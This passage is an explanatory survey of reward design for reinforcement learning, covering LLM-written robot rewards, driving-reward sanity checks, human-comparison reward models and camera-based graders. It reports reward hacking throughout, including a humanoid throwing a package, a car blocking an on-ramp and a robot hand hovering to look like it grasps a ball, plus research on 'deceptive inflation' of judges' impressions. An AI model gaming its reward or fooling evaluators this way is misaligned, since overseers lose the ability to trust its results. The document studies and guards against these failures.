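The statistics can reveal some simple faults. If the reward for holding an object stays at zero, for example, the policy may never have reached the object, and the model can add a reward for getting closer. Eureka's rewards did better than those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

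*DrEureka* (2024) extended the method to real robots by having the language model also choose the ranges for the randomised physics. On quadruped walking, its results were competitive with those of human-designed rewards and ranges, and a real quadruped learned to balance and walk on a yoga ball. DrEureka also asked the model to consider safety when writing the reward, which made the rewards harder to hack, according to *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026).

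Lee and colleagues criticise Eureka for relying on numbers such as the success rate. In one of their tasks, a simulated humanoid had to walk up to a package, stand behind it, and push it to a goal while staying in contact with it. With Eureka's reward, the humanoid threw the package to the goal instead. The success check measures only where the package ends up, so throwing counts the same as pushing, and the language model receives no sign that anything needs fixing.

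The Reward Design Agent (RDA) uses a model that can interpret video to evaluate trained policies. RDA first breaks the instruction into subtasks and writes candidate rewards with a term for each subtask. After training, it scores every subtask from video and explains what went wrong, then uses the explanations to revise both the subtasks and the reward code.

In one round, the humanoid pushed the package with its torso. RDA detected the weak hand contact and multiplied the reward for forward motion by the lower of the two hands' contact scores, so the policy no longer got any reward for moving the package without using both hands. If the left hand scored 0.8 and the right hand 0, multiplying by the average would still have given 40% of the reward, while multiplying by the minimum gives none.

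Lee and colleagues compared the methods on 12 tabletop tasks and four harder humanoid tasks, all in simulation. They measured success with each task's own check, and had GPT-4.1 rate from video how closely the behaviour followed the instruction, on a scale they converted to run from 0 to 1:

| Reward | Tabletop success | Tabletop rating | Humanoid success | Humanoid rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
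| RDA | 90% | 0.95 | 42% | 0.70 |
| Eureka | 87% | 0.87 | 52% | 0.47 |
| Dense, written by people | 74% | 0.68 | 5% | 0.16 |
| Sparse | 17% | 0.28 | 0% | 0.07 |

(For the human-written dense rewards on the humanoid tasks, the paper's text gives slightly higher figures, 8% and 0.25.)

RDA followed the humanoid instructions much more closely than Eureka but completed fewer of the tasks. The success check accepts a thrown package, so the person giving the instruction would reject some of Eureka's successes. In the package task, RDA's policy reached 100% success early on with a rating of only 0.30, and further revisions raised the rating to 0.68.

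Video analysis accounted for most of the improvement. In tests on two of the tasks, adding it to a version of Eureka that continued from its best earlier policy raised the rating from 0.35 to 0.82 and the success rate from 55% to 83%. Breaking the instruction into subtasks brought the success rate to 100% but hardly changed the rating.

The ratings are weaker evidence than the success rates. No people rated the videos. RDA used GPT-5 to judge and revise the policies, and another OpenAI model produced the final ratings, so the two models may miss the same faults. Lee and colleagues also had to write the instructions for the humanoid tasks, because the benchmark had none. Policies trained with the human-written rewards were therefore rated on how well they followed instructions that the reward designers had never seen, although this doesn't explain their low success rates.

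Automation also requires a lot of training. For each humanoid task, RDA tried eight rewards in each of five rounds, a total of 40 training runs. When it tried only one reward per round, the success rate in the tests fell from 100% to 20%.

Some problems remained even with more candidates. In a basketball task, the humanoid had to catch a ball and throw it into the basket. The reward for catching the ball kept discouraging the humanoid from trying to throw it, because letting go meant giving up a reward it already had for one it had not yet found.

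## Errors found in reward functions for self-driving cars

An engineer who sees a walking robot scrape its calves can add a penalty to its reward, but driving mistakes can kill people, so it makes sense to look for faults in a driving reward before anyone trains on it. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) looked for such faults in published research. They gathered 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, including all those they could find from the leading robotics and machine learning venues. They studied ten in detail and wrote to the papers' researchers for missing information.

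They devised eight "sanity checks". Failing any of the first four means the reward function has a fault, while failing one of the others is only a warning.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for ways of driving instead of outcomes, without a guarantee that this is harmless? | 13 of 19 papers clearly added such shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| Does it rank two drives as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
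| Does it accept only reasonable risks? | 0 of 9 required safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| Can a policy learn a loophole? | No blatant case, one mild one |
| Does it leave out something that matters? | No count |
| Does it count the same outcome twice? | No count |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Does the paper leave out part of the problem's definition? | 9 of 10 |

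The shaping terms included rewards for overtaking and penalties for changing lanes or leaving the middle of the lane. The behaviour they encourage is usually good, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Potential-based shaping would have avoided the problem because it is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged, but none of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping separated it from the true reward or discussed such a guarantee. The mild loophole was in a racing game, where the reward for staying near the centre of the track kept the cars off the best racing line.

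### Crashing compared with staying parked

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway along its route with a car that never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car. However, the reward published with the driving simulator CARLA gave 1 point for each metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 for total collision damage. They estimate that a car that crashes halfway along a 1 km route earns 501 points and a parked car earns 0.

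A reward can pass this check and still tolerate terrible driving. Suppose arriving earns 100, crashing costs 100 and staying parked earns 0. The crash now scores below the parked car, as it should. But if a driver crashes on a fraction q of trips, the average reward per trip is

100(1 − q) − 100q = 100 − 200q

which is above 0 whenever q is less than one half. A driver who crashes on 49% of trips averages 2 points, so this reward ranks that driver above one who stays at home.

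The third check is to find this break-even point. Moving it to one crash in 10,000 trips would require a crash penalty of 999,900 instead of 100.

Knox and colleagues converted the break-even points into kilometres per collision, again assuming that crashes happen halfway through a trip. With the reward above, a car breaks even at one successful trip per crash, or 15 km per collision if each trip is 10 km. The two published rewards that passed the crash test had break-even points of 0.11 km and 1.02 km per collision. Even under the stricter of these, a car could break even while crashing about 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

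These figures depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, and they omit the discount that most of the papers used in training. One of the nine rewards was for the racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Still, different assumptions would have to change the result enormously to close a gap of 2,000.

A practical argument for small crash penalties is that, with a large one, an untrained controller may never learn to move, like the walking robot that stands still. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a better policy or, as with walking robots, raise the penalty during training. Either way, the final reward should reflect the risk people would accept.

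Choosing that value is hard because the parts of a driving reward have different units. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing them all in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a trip is worth $20 to its passenger (an invented figure), a reward with only these two terms totals zero at one death per 580,000 trips.

Expressing rewards in money does not determine what to measure. If a car is rewarded for the share of the route it completes, a service that always stops halfway gets the same average reward as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second service.

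### Experts who tuned a reward by trial and error

All the driving researchers who described their process had trained a policy, looked at the result and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied. Booth, Knox and colleagues studied how this process affects the reward in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). Of the 24 experts they surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

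The study used a small simulated task called Hungry-Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and walls block some routes. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry.

The designer writes four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 such rewards with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that learns the return after each action. They scored each reward by its fed steps over all of training, so fast learning also raised the score. One reward averaged about 94,000 fed steps with a discount of 0.8 but about 12,600 with 0.99. The rankings of all the rewards under the two discounts had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would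 mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

Changing the algorithm had similar effects. Over ten runs each, agents trained with one reward averaged 232,055 fed steps with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In 30 further runs, the gap narrowed to roughly 139,000 against 15,000. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted when it works well with the algorithm and settings used to tune it but does worse than another reward across a wider range of them. Overfitting also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair, because the reward may suit the one its designer used.

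The researchers then gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Most were students, including 17 PhD students. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 had overfitted it, meaning that a reward they had tried earlier did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms.

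Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted a reward function whose best policy was wrong in some layouts. Twenty-five of the reward functions were correct when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 were correct when they were in opposite corners.

Most participants had rated how good each situation was, without considering how the ratings would add up. One gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and 1 for neither. The best policy under these seemingly sensible ratings is to stand at the water and drink for ever.

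A rough calculation shows why, if the food is nine steps from the water. An agent that reaches the food can eat for about ten steps before it gets thirsty, earning 0.7 more per step than it would by standing at the water, or 7 in total. It then walks back hungry and thirsty for nine steps, earning 1.3 less per step, or 11.7 in total, so the round trip loses more than it gains.

Nearly all participants (97%) added rewards for partial progress, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain score. The study covers only one toy task with a known correct score. Similar mistakes would be harder to find in driving, which has no agreed score.

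### Comparing a reward with a person's rankings

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a way to check a reward without training a policy. A person ranks some possible outcomes, the reward ranks the same outcomes by their return, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the rankings agree. If there are no ties, it is

(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

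so it runs from −1 to 1. The full formula also adjusts for ties.

In one driving example, a safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A driver who arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks this driver above the parked car. If a person reverses that ranking but agrees with the rest, five of the six pairs match and the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Raising the crash penalty to 1,000 would bring it to 1. The comparison still would not show whether the reward ranks driving with a risk of one crash in a thousand trips above staying parked, because nobody was asked to rank that risk.

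Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who chose between reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty. When participants had the coefficient, their success rate at picking rewards that produced good policies rose by 41%, and they reported a lower mental workload. Most (82%) preferred having it to seeing the reward functions alone. The improvements were statistically significant, but participants selected rewards rather than writing them, and the task was again a small grid.

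Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, describe how someone without expertise could build a reward from a description of the task:

1. List the objectives and keep asking why each one matters. "Avoid traffic", for example, becomes "minimise time". Then find something measurable for each objective, such as the trip's duration in seconds.
2. Draw a graph of which measurements affect which others, and let an algorithm choose the cheapest set that accounts for all the important ones. This is meant to avoid counting the same outcome twice.
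3. Ask a person to choose between pairs of imaginary trips. Each answer rules out some of the possible weights, and the next question aims to split the remaining range roughly in half.

If a reward function has only two terms, their relative weight can be expressed as a direction within a 90-degree range. Ten answers that each halve that range narrow it to less than a tenth of a degree.

Shi and Knox focus on the process and its theory and leave its use with a human annotator to later work, so there is much less evidence for the process than for the alignment coefficient. The third step also relies on consistent answers, because one wrong answer can permanently rule out the correct weights. The framework does not guarantee good measurements either. One of its examples uses peak acceleration or jerk to represent collisions, but a car may have to brake hard to avoid a collision.

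### When a reward is hackable

The reward used in training is often a proxy for the true reward, which measures what the designer really wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition of when this is risky. Let J₁(π) be a policy's expected return under the true reward and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

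J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, switching from π′ to π can raise the proxy return while lowering the true one.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, the robot earns more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms. The proxy is therefore hackable with respect to the true reward. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is safe as long as the robot either always or never cleans a given room, because no choice of rooms then earns more than another under the proxy but less under the true reward.

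Even this proxy is hackable once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 under both rewards. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic 90% of the time earns 0.9 under the proxy but 1.9 under the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can choose actions with any probabilities, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. The result still holds when considering only policies that do well on the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic. The proof relies on a policy's return being a weighted sum of how often it visits each situation and takes each action there. Small changes in those frequencies can therefore break any tie between policies, and can break it differently under the two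 rewards.

The theorem requires a finite number of situations and actions, a reward that depends only on the current situation and action, and policies that can vary continuously. For any finite set of policies that differ in the situations they visit or the actions they take, there is a proxy that is informative, unhackable and not a copy of the true reward's ranking.

A proxy reward counts as "hackable" even if the only policies it ranks wrongly are ones that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes. Its proxy would undervalue a policy that also solved climate change, but the robot is unlikely to learn such a policy. They say that their definition may be too strict and that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking.

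*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking by the results of training. The definition starts with a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs if a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. By this definition, a car trained on a slightly wrong reward is not reward hacking if it still drives better than people.

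### Larger networks and a blocked on-ramp

Experiments can show how often imperfect proxy reward functions lead to bad behaviour. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (*The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, 2022) wrote nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks: traffic control, COVID restrictions, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained policies of different sizes on each proxy and measured the true reward separately.

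In one task, a policy controlled a car joining a motorway from an on-ramp, among simulated human drivers. The true reward favoured short journeys and little acceleration, while the proxy reward replaced journey time with the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, but larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which let the other cars keep their speed.

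Suppose nine cars are on the motorway and one is on the ramp. If the tenth car merges and everyone drives at 26 m/s, the average speed is 26. If it stays on the ramp and the others drive at 30 m/s, the average is 27, even though one passenger never arrives. (These speeds are invented.)

With five of the nine proxies, true reward fell as the policies became more capable, and in four of these cases it fell suddenly. An engineer who tested only smaller networks could therefore have missed the problem. In the Atari game, true reward also fell with longer training, after rising at first. When the researchers let a car choose its acceleration more precisely, its proxy score hardly changed but its true reward fell.

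More capable policies did not always do worse. In another version of the Atari game, the proxy rewarded survival and penalised shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks survived longer and also scored more points. In the insulin task, larger networks lowered the patients' medical risk, and the true reward fell only because Pan and colleagues had defined it as the cost of treatment. The count of five therefore depends partly on how they defined the true rewards.

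A high correlation between the proxy and the true reward did not rule out reward hacking. In most tasks the two stayed positively correlated even after training on the proxy had reduced the true reward. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector they tested did little better than chance on at least one task.

### The written reward as evidence

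If designers cannot foresee every situation, a robot could treat their reward as a clue to what they want. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose inferring the true reward from two things, the reward that the designer wrote and the situations in which the designer expected it to work. In probabilities, this is

P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward, training situations) × P(true reward)

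where ∝ means "is proportional to". The middle term is high if the written reward would have produced good behaviour in training.

Suppose a designer tests a car on maps with only asphalt and grass. The reward deducts 1 point per minute and 20 for driving on grass, and has no term for gravel. A new map has a gravel shortcut that saves five minutes. Under the written reward, the car should take it. But the missing penalty is no evidence that gravel is safe, because gravel never came up and the designer could have written the same reward even if it did 50 points of damage. If gravel is equally likely to be harmless or to do that much damage, the shortcut is worth 5 − 25 = −20 points on average, and the car should stay on the asphalt. The penalty for grass is better evidence, because the designer saw how it affected the car.

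Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan cautiously when it is unsure about the true reward. Their experiments suggest that this can reduce side effects and reward hacking, but a cautious car may also avoid gravel that is safe. The Hungry-Thirsty study supports the assumption behind this method, since many of its experts wrote rewards that were right in some layouts and wrong in others.

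*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method of searching for situations that expose errors in a reward function while the designer can still change it. In one case, the method found a road with only two other vehicles where the reward led the car to crash. A simple measure of difficulty would have rated this road as easy. The method recovered good rewards faster than choosing roads at random or by difficulty, but the tests used simulated designers.

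### A wrong goal learned from a correct reward

A robot can also pursue the wrong goal even when the reward is correct, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Suppose a delivery car earns 1 for stopping at the customer's address and 0 otherwise, and on every training map the customer lives in the last house on the street. A policy that drives to the end of the street then earns full reward, just like one that reads the address. If the car learns the first policy and a customer in a new town lives halfway along the street, the car will still drive skilfully, but it will pass the house and stop at the end.

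An engineer can tell this problem from a faulty reward by computing the reward for the bad behaviour. The car on the ramp earned a high proxy reward for blocking traffic, so the reward needed changing. The delivery car earns 0 for its mistake, so rewriting the reward would not help. The car needs to train on maps where customers live in different places. The sanity checks and the alignment coefficient cannot detect the problem because they test only the reward. The problem arises because the training data fit two explanations equally well, as in the brake-light mistake in imitation learning.

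Training sometimes produces a policy that fails even though the reward function's best policy is correct and the surroundings have not changed. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had simulated needs and earned reward for satisfying them. The agents also had an easy action that reset their needs. They learned to use it and stopped solving the task, although solving it would have earned the most reward. Because this happened during training, it was not goal misgeneralisation.

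## Learning a reward from human comparisons

The designers of driving rewards had to assign numbers to crashes, delays and lane changes. Another approach is to show people short recordings of a robot, ask which one they prefer, and train a model on their answers to supply the numbers. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) to teach a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do a backflip.

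A backflip is easy to recognise but hard to describe in a formula. For comparison, the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). Their formula multiplied Hopper's backward roll by a factor that grew with its height and two other measurements. The robot learned to flip with this reward too, but much less elegantly.

### From clips to a reward

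The method repeats five steps:

1. The policy moves the robot in simulation, at first more or less at random.
2. A program cuts clips of about 1.5 seconds from the recordings and shows a person two at a time.
3. The person picks the better clip, calls it a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the program discards the pair.
4. Supervised learning trains a reward model to predict the person's choices so far.
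5. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to earn as much as possible from the reward model, and the new behaviour provides new clips.

All of this happens at the same time. Teaching the backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while Hopper accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The compared pairs contain 45 minutes of movement, so the person saw only about 1% of what the robot did, and the reward model scored the rest.

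Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of the comparisons, then showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. This was only a rough way to find informative pairs, and on some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

The researchers judged the backflip clips themselves. They also tested the method on eight standard robotics tasks, and for most of these they hired contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm to judge the clips. Each task had a known reward, which the learner never received. With 700 human comparisons per task, the policies did nearly as well as policies trained on the known reward, although each result with human judges came from a single run. On a four-legged robot, training on people's choices worked better than training on choices computed from the true reward. People had been told to prefer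 an upright robot, which apparently served as useful reward shaping.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

The reward model gives a reward to every step of a clip. If R_A and R_B are the totals for clips A and B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / ( exp(R_A) + exp(R_B) ) = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)) )

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Chess rating systems similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict who will win. If clip A's total is 2 higher than clip B's, the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%, that a person prefers A.

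| Difference in total reward | Chance of preferring the higher clip |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 98% |

Training minimises −log of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. If the model's reward for clip A is 2 higher than for clip B, the loss is 0.13 if the person picks A and 2.13 if the person picks B. A surprising choice therefore changes the rewards much more than an expected one. One choice does not show which moment made a clip better, but movements that keep appearing in preferred clips gradually gain reward.

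Under the formula, people almost never choose wrongly when the difference is large, but anyone can press the wrong key. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random. This lowers the 88% to about 84% and caps every prediction at 95%. It also reduces the loss from a single slip on two clips that differ by 10 from 10 to about 3, so the slip has less effect on training.

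The researchers found that people could compare clips much more consistently than they could score them, although a score would seem to provide more information than a choice. On the robotics tasks, comparisons also worked much better than scores even when a program supplied the scores with perfect accuracy, probably because the scores varied so much in size. Newer systems such as Robometer, a reward model that evaluates robots from video, still use comparisons.

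### What comparisons leave open

Since the predictions depend only on differences in total reward between clips, adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change them when the clips are equally long. The constant is also harmless in training if all attempts last equally long, but if an attempt can end early, a negative constant can make falling over immediately the best policy, as with the walking robots. Christiano and colleagues made all attempts the same length for a different reason. They wanted the comparisons to be the only source of information about the goal, and ending an attempt when the robot fell would have revealed part of the task.

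Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what unlimited comparisons could determine about the reward if people followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Comparing clips of every length would determine the reward for every physically possible step. Comparing only whole attempts would leave only harmless differences undetermined, namely potential-based shaping and the rewards in situations the robot can never reach.

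These results depend on people making mistakes. Suppose a flip is worth 10, a hop 6 and a fall 0. If Hopper lands only half its flips and falls on the rest, trying to flip averages 5, so it should hop. If the hop is worth 2 instead, it should try to flip. A person who always picked the better clip would make the same choices in both cases, so we couldn't tell from the comparisons whether the flip is worth the risk. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the person would prefer the hop to the fall 99.8% of the time when the hop is worth 6, but only 88% of the time when it is worth 2, so we can use the rate of mistakes to estimate how much better the hop is. But if those mistakes came from boredom, the learned reward for hopping would be too close to the reward for falling.

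### The hand that seemed to hold a ball

In another of the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. It learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. People preferred these clips, so the reward model learned to reward hovering.

The failure came from the clips, which were filmed with one camera and so did not show how far the hand was from the ball. People chose sensibly given what they saw, the reward model predicted their choices correctly, and the policy earned the predicted reward. *Specification gaming* classes this as inaccurate human feedback, as opposed to a reward model that generalises poorly from accurate feedback.

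*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies judges who see only part of a situation. It assumes that a judge forms a belief about what happened and compares clips by the return expected under that belief. Under this assumption, even with unlimited comparisons, the usual method learns how good an attempt looks to the judge and trains the policy that looks best.

For example, suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and hovering 0, and the judge is 90% sure that a clip of either one shows a real grasp, so both earn 0.9. If the hand grasps the ball on 60% of attempts and visibly fails on the rest, trying to grasp earns 0.54 on average, while hovering earns 0.9. More comparisons from the same camera would only make the estimate of 0.9 more precise. A more suspicious judge would not help either, because at 10% confidence hovering would still earn more than trying to grasp (0.1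 compared with 0.06).

The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. People could then tell a real grasp from hovering and prefer the grasp. A second camera or a touch sensor could have provided the same information. More labels could correct the success classifier for the memory card, but here they would have helped only once people could see the mistake.

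Some qualities of a robot's behaviour are not visible on video. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties for high motor torque from their robotics tasks because people cannot see torque in a clip. An engineer who wants to protect a robot's motors would have to add that penalty by hand.

Lang and colleagues call behaviour like the false grasp "deceptive inflation". The term doesn't imply that the hand intended to deceive anyone, only that the policy looks better to the judge than the truly best policy and that the judge overestimates it more than it overestimates the best one. In the opposite fault, "overjustification", a policy gives up real reward so that the judge will not underestimate it. For example, a hand might hold the ball properly but keep stopping to show its grip to the camera. Lang and colleagues prove that when judges' limited view makes training settle on a worse policy,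 that policy has at least one of these faults.

A learner that knew exactly what the judge believed could still be stuck. In the example, it would know only that

0.9 × (reward for grasping) + 0.1 × (reward for hovering) = 0.9

Rewards of 1 for grasping and 0 for hovering fit this equation, but so do rewards of 0 for grasping and 9 for hovering. Other clips can settle which pair is right if they show grasping and hovering distinctly. Lang and colleagues tested a method that accounts for what the judge can see, using four versions of a small simulated software-installation task. It found the best policy in three versions, once by luck, while the usual method found it in none.

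### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behaviour rather than a judge's preferences. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Unlike behaviour cloning, this produces a reward that can train a policy through trial and error. Inverse reward design makes a similar inference, but from the reward that a designer wrote. Inverse reinforcement learning needs someone who can perform the task, so it would be hard to use to teach a one-legged robot to backflip.

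Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. A driver who takes a quiet road for 25 minutes instead of a motorway for 20 may dislike traffic, want to avoid a toll or enjoy the view. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. Under that reward all policies are equally good, so the expert's policy is among the best. Watching the same drive a thousand times would not rule out any of these explanations. Ng and Russell therefore also required the reward to clearly separate the expert's behaviour from the alternatives.

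Comparisons rule out the zero reward much more easily. Under that reward, each clip in a pair has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred, which fits the data badly as soon as a person shows a consistent preference.

This ambiguity is sometimes harmless. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as travel time and lane changes. Their algorithm may never find the right weights, but its policy performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's reward. This is possible because two drivers who both average 25 minutes and two lane changes get the same average reward whatever the weights are.

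The choice of explanation can matter a great deal on a new map. If the quiet road has a toll and the motorway is free, a car that learned to avoid traffic takes the quiet road, while one that learned to avoid tolls takes the motorway. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments can help to resolve the ambiguity. They study experts whose actions are partly random. Some randomness helps, as it does with comparisons, because an expert who makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones reveals how serious each mistake is. Skalse and colleagues show that a perfect expert reveals less about the reward.

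### Accurate on the clips, wrong for the policy

Like the success classifier for the memory card, a reward model can be accurate on its original clips and still train a bad policy, because the policy reaches situations that were rare or absent in those clips.

Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In the video game Pong, the resulting policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) explains that the reward model could overestimate the reward in situations on which it had no feedback. Collecting new comparisons throughout training corrects such errors, much as DAgger collects expert labels for situations that the learner has reached.

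McKinney, Duan and colleagues found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model that worked well for one policy can fail when it is reused to train a new one from scratch. The new policy may reach situations that the original policy never visited while people were judging its clips.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) mathematically analyses how a reward model's average error on its data relates to the policy's regret, which is the true return it loses relative to the best policy. If the data cover every situation, a small enough error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic data distributions for which a reward model with that error can lead to high regret. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how often high regret occurs.

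Rare situations explain how both results can be true. Suppose a robot adopts a strange posture in 1 of 1,000 recorded attempts, and the reward model overrates that attempt by 10 but scores the others correctly. Its average error is only 0.01, yet training could produce a policy that adopts the posture on every attempt and is overrated by 10 each time. To guarantee that the model overrates the posture by no more than 1, the average error would have to be at most 0.001, and a rarer posture would require an even lower average error.

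Engineers often try to prevent such shifts with regularisation, which here means a penalty for departing from a reference policy, such as the one that produced the data. A strict limit would work in this example. If the new policy could do nothing more than five times as often as the reference policy, its average error would be at most 0.05. The usual penalty is softer and grows only with the logarithm of how much more common a behaviour becomes. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the probability of each behaviour by exp(reward/weight), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the posture earns 10 and everything else earns 0, the result depends heavily on the weight:

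| Weight of the penalty | Share of attempts with the strange posture |
|---|---|
| 1 | 96% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 4 | 1% |

Fluri and colleagues also prove that regularisation does not remove the problem in general. A heavy penalty also holds back equally rare good behaviour. If the reference policy did a backflip once in 1,000 attempts and the backflip earned 10, the table would apply to it too. Regularisation is therefore most useful when the reference policy already does the task fairly well, for instance after training on demonstrations. It would have helped little with Hopper, which started with random movements.

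## Camera-based reward models and the robot that opened the wrong drawer

The reward model used to train Hopper to flip could score only backflips. That is enough for a robot with one job, but a VLA that follows written instructions may have to wipe a table and then load a dishwasher. To improve it by trial and error, engineers need a reward for each instruction. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* that designing rewards one task at a time takes more work with every task a general policy adds.

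Researchers have therefore started to train general reward models, which take a video of a robot and a written instruction and output a score. Most are vision-language models trained further on robot videos. These reward models need only a camera, so they also work where no simulator can report how far a drawer has moved. In a survey of 114 methods, Liang, Lin and colleagues found that the scores measure different things. Some models estimate whether the task is finished, while others estimate how far along it is, which of two attempts is better, or how much time or reward is still to come.

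### Grades from 1 to 5

*ROBOREWARD* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) presents two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained to grade the end of an attempt. A grade of 1 means nothing relevant to the task has changed, 3 means good progress with a major requirement unmet, and 5 means the result meets every requirement.

They chose grades after comparing several kinds of reward in simulation. For each kind, they trained a vision-language model to predict the reward from video, then trained policies on the predictions. Policies trained on predicted progress did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward, while those trained on predicted success labels did much worse. Five grades worked about as well as a continuous score, and people can assign grades more consistently than continuous scores.

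A model can't learn to grade bad attempts without examples of them, but most public robot data consist of successful demonstrations. The researchers therefore used successful videos to create examples of failure. For instance, they paired a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot with an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf, so that the video showed only partial progress, or to clean the pot, so that it showed none. They also cut videos short and kept the original instruction. Some real failures came from RoboArena, a project where people test policies on real robot arms and score the results.

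Training on the artificial failures cut the smaller model's average error from 1.45 grades to 0.85 on 2,831 test videos whose grades people had checked. The larger model had an average error of 0.67, the lowest of the 22 models tested, just ahead of GPT-5 mini at 0.69.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues then used the larger model to train a real arm on two tasks. The arm already had a diffusion policy, which turns random numbers into motor commands. Their algorithm, DSRL, left this policy unchanged and learned which input numbers led to better attempts. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

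| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general model that Google trained for robotics, had an average error of 0.91 grades on the test videos. The 0.24-grade difference between its average error and RoboReward's coincided with a large difference in what the arm learned.

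### Progress, success and comparisons

A successful demonstration is easy to label with progress, because a program can assign 0.5 to the frame halfway through. A failed attempt is harder to label because the robot might pick up a marker, drop it and pick it up again, and somebody would have to decide how much progress each frame shows.

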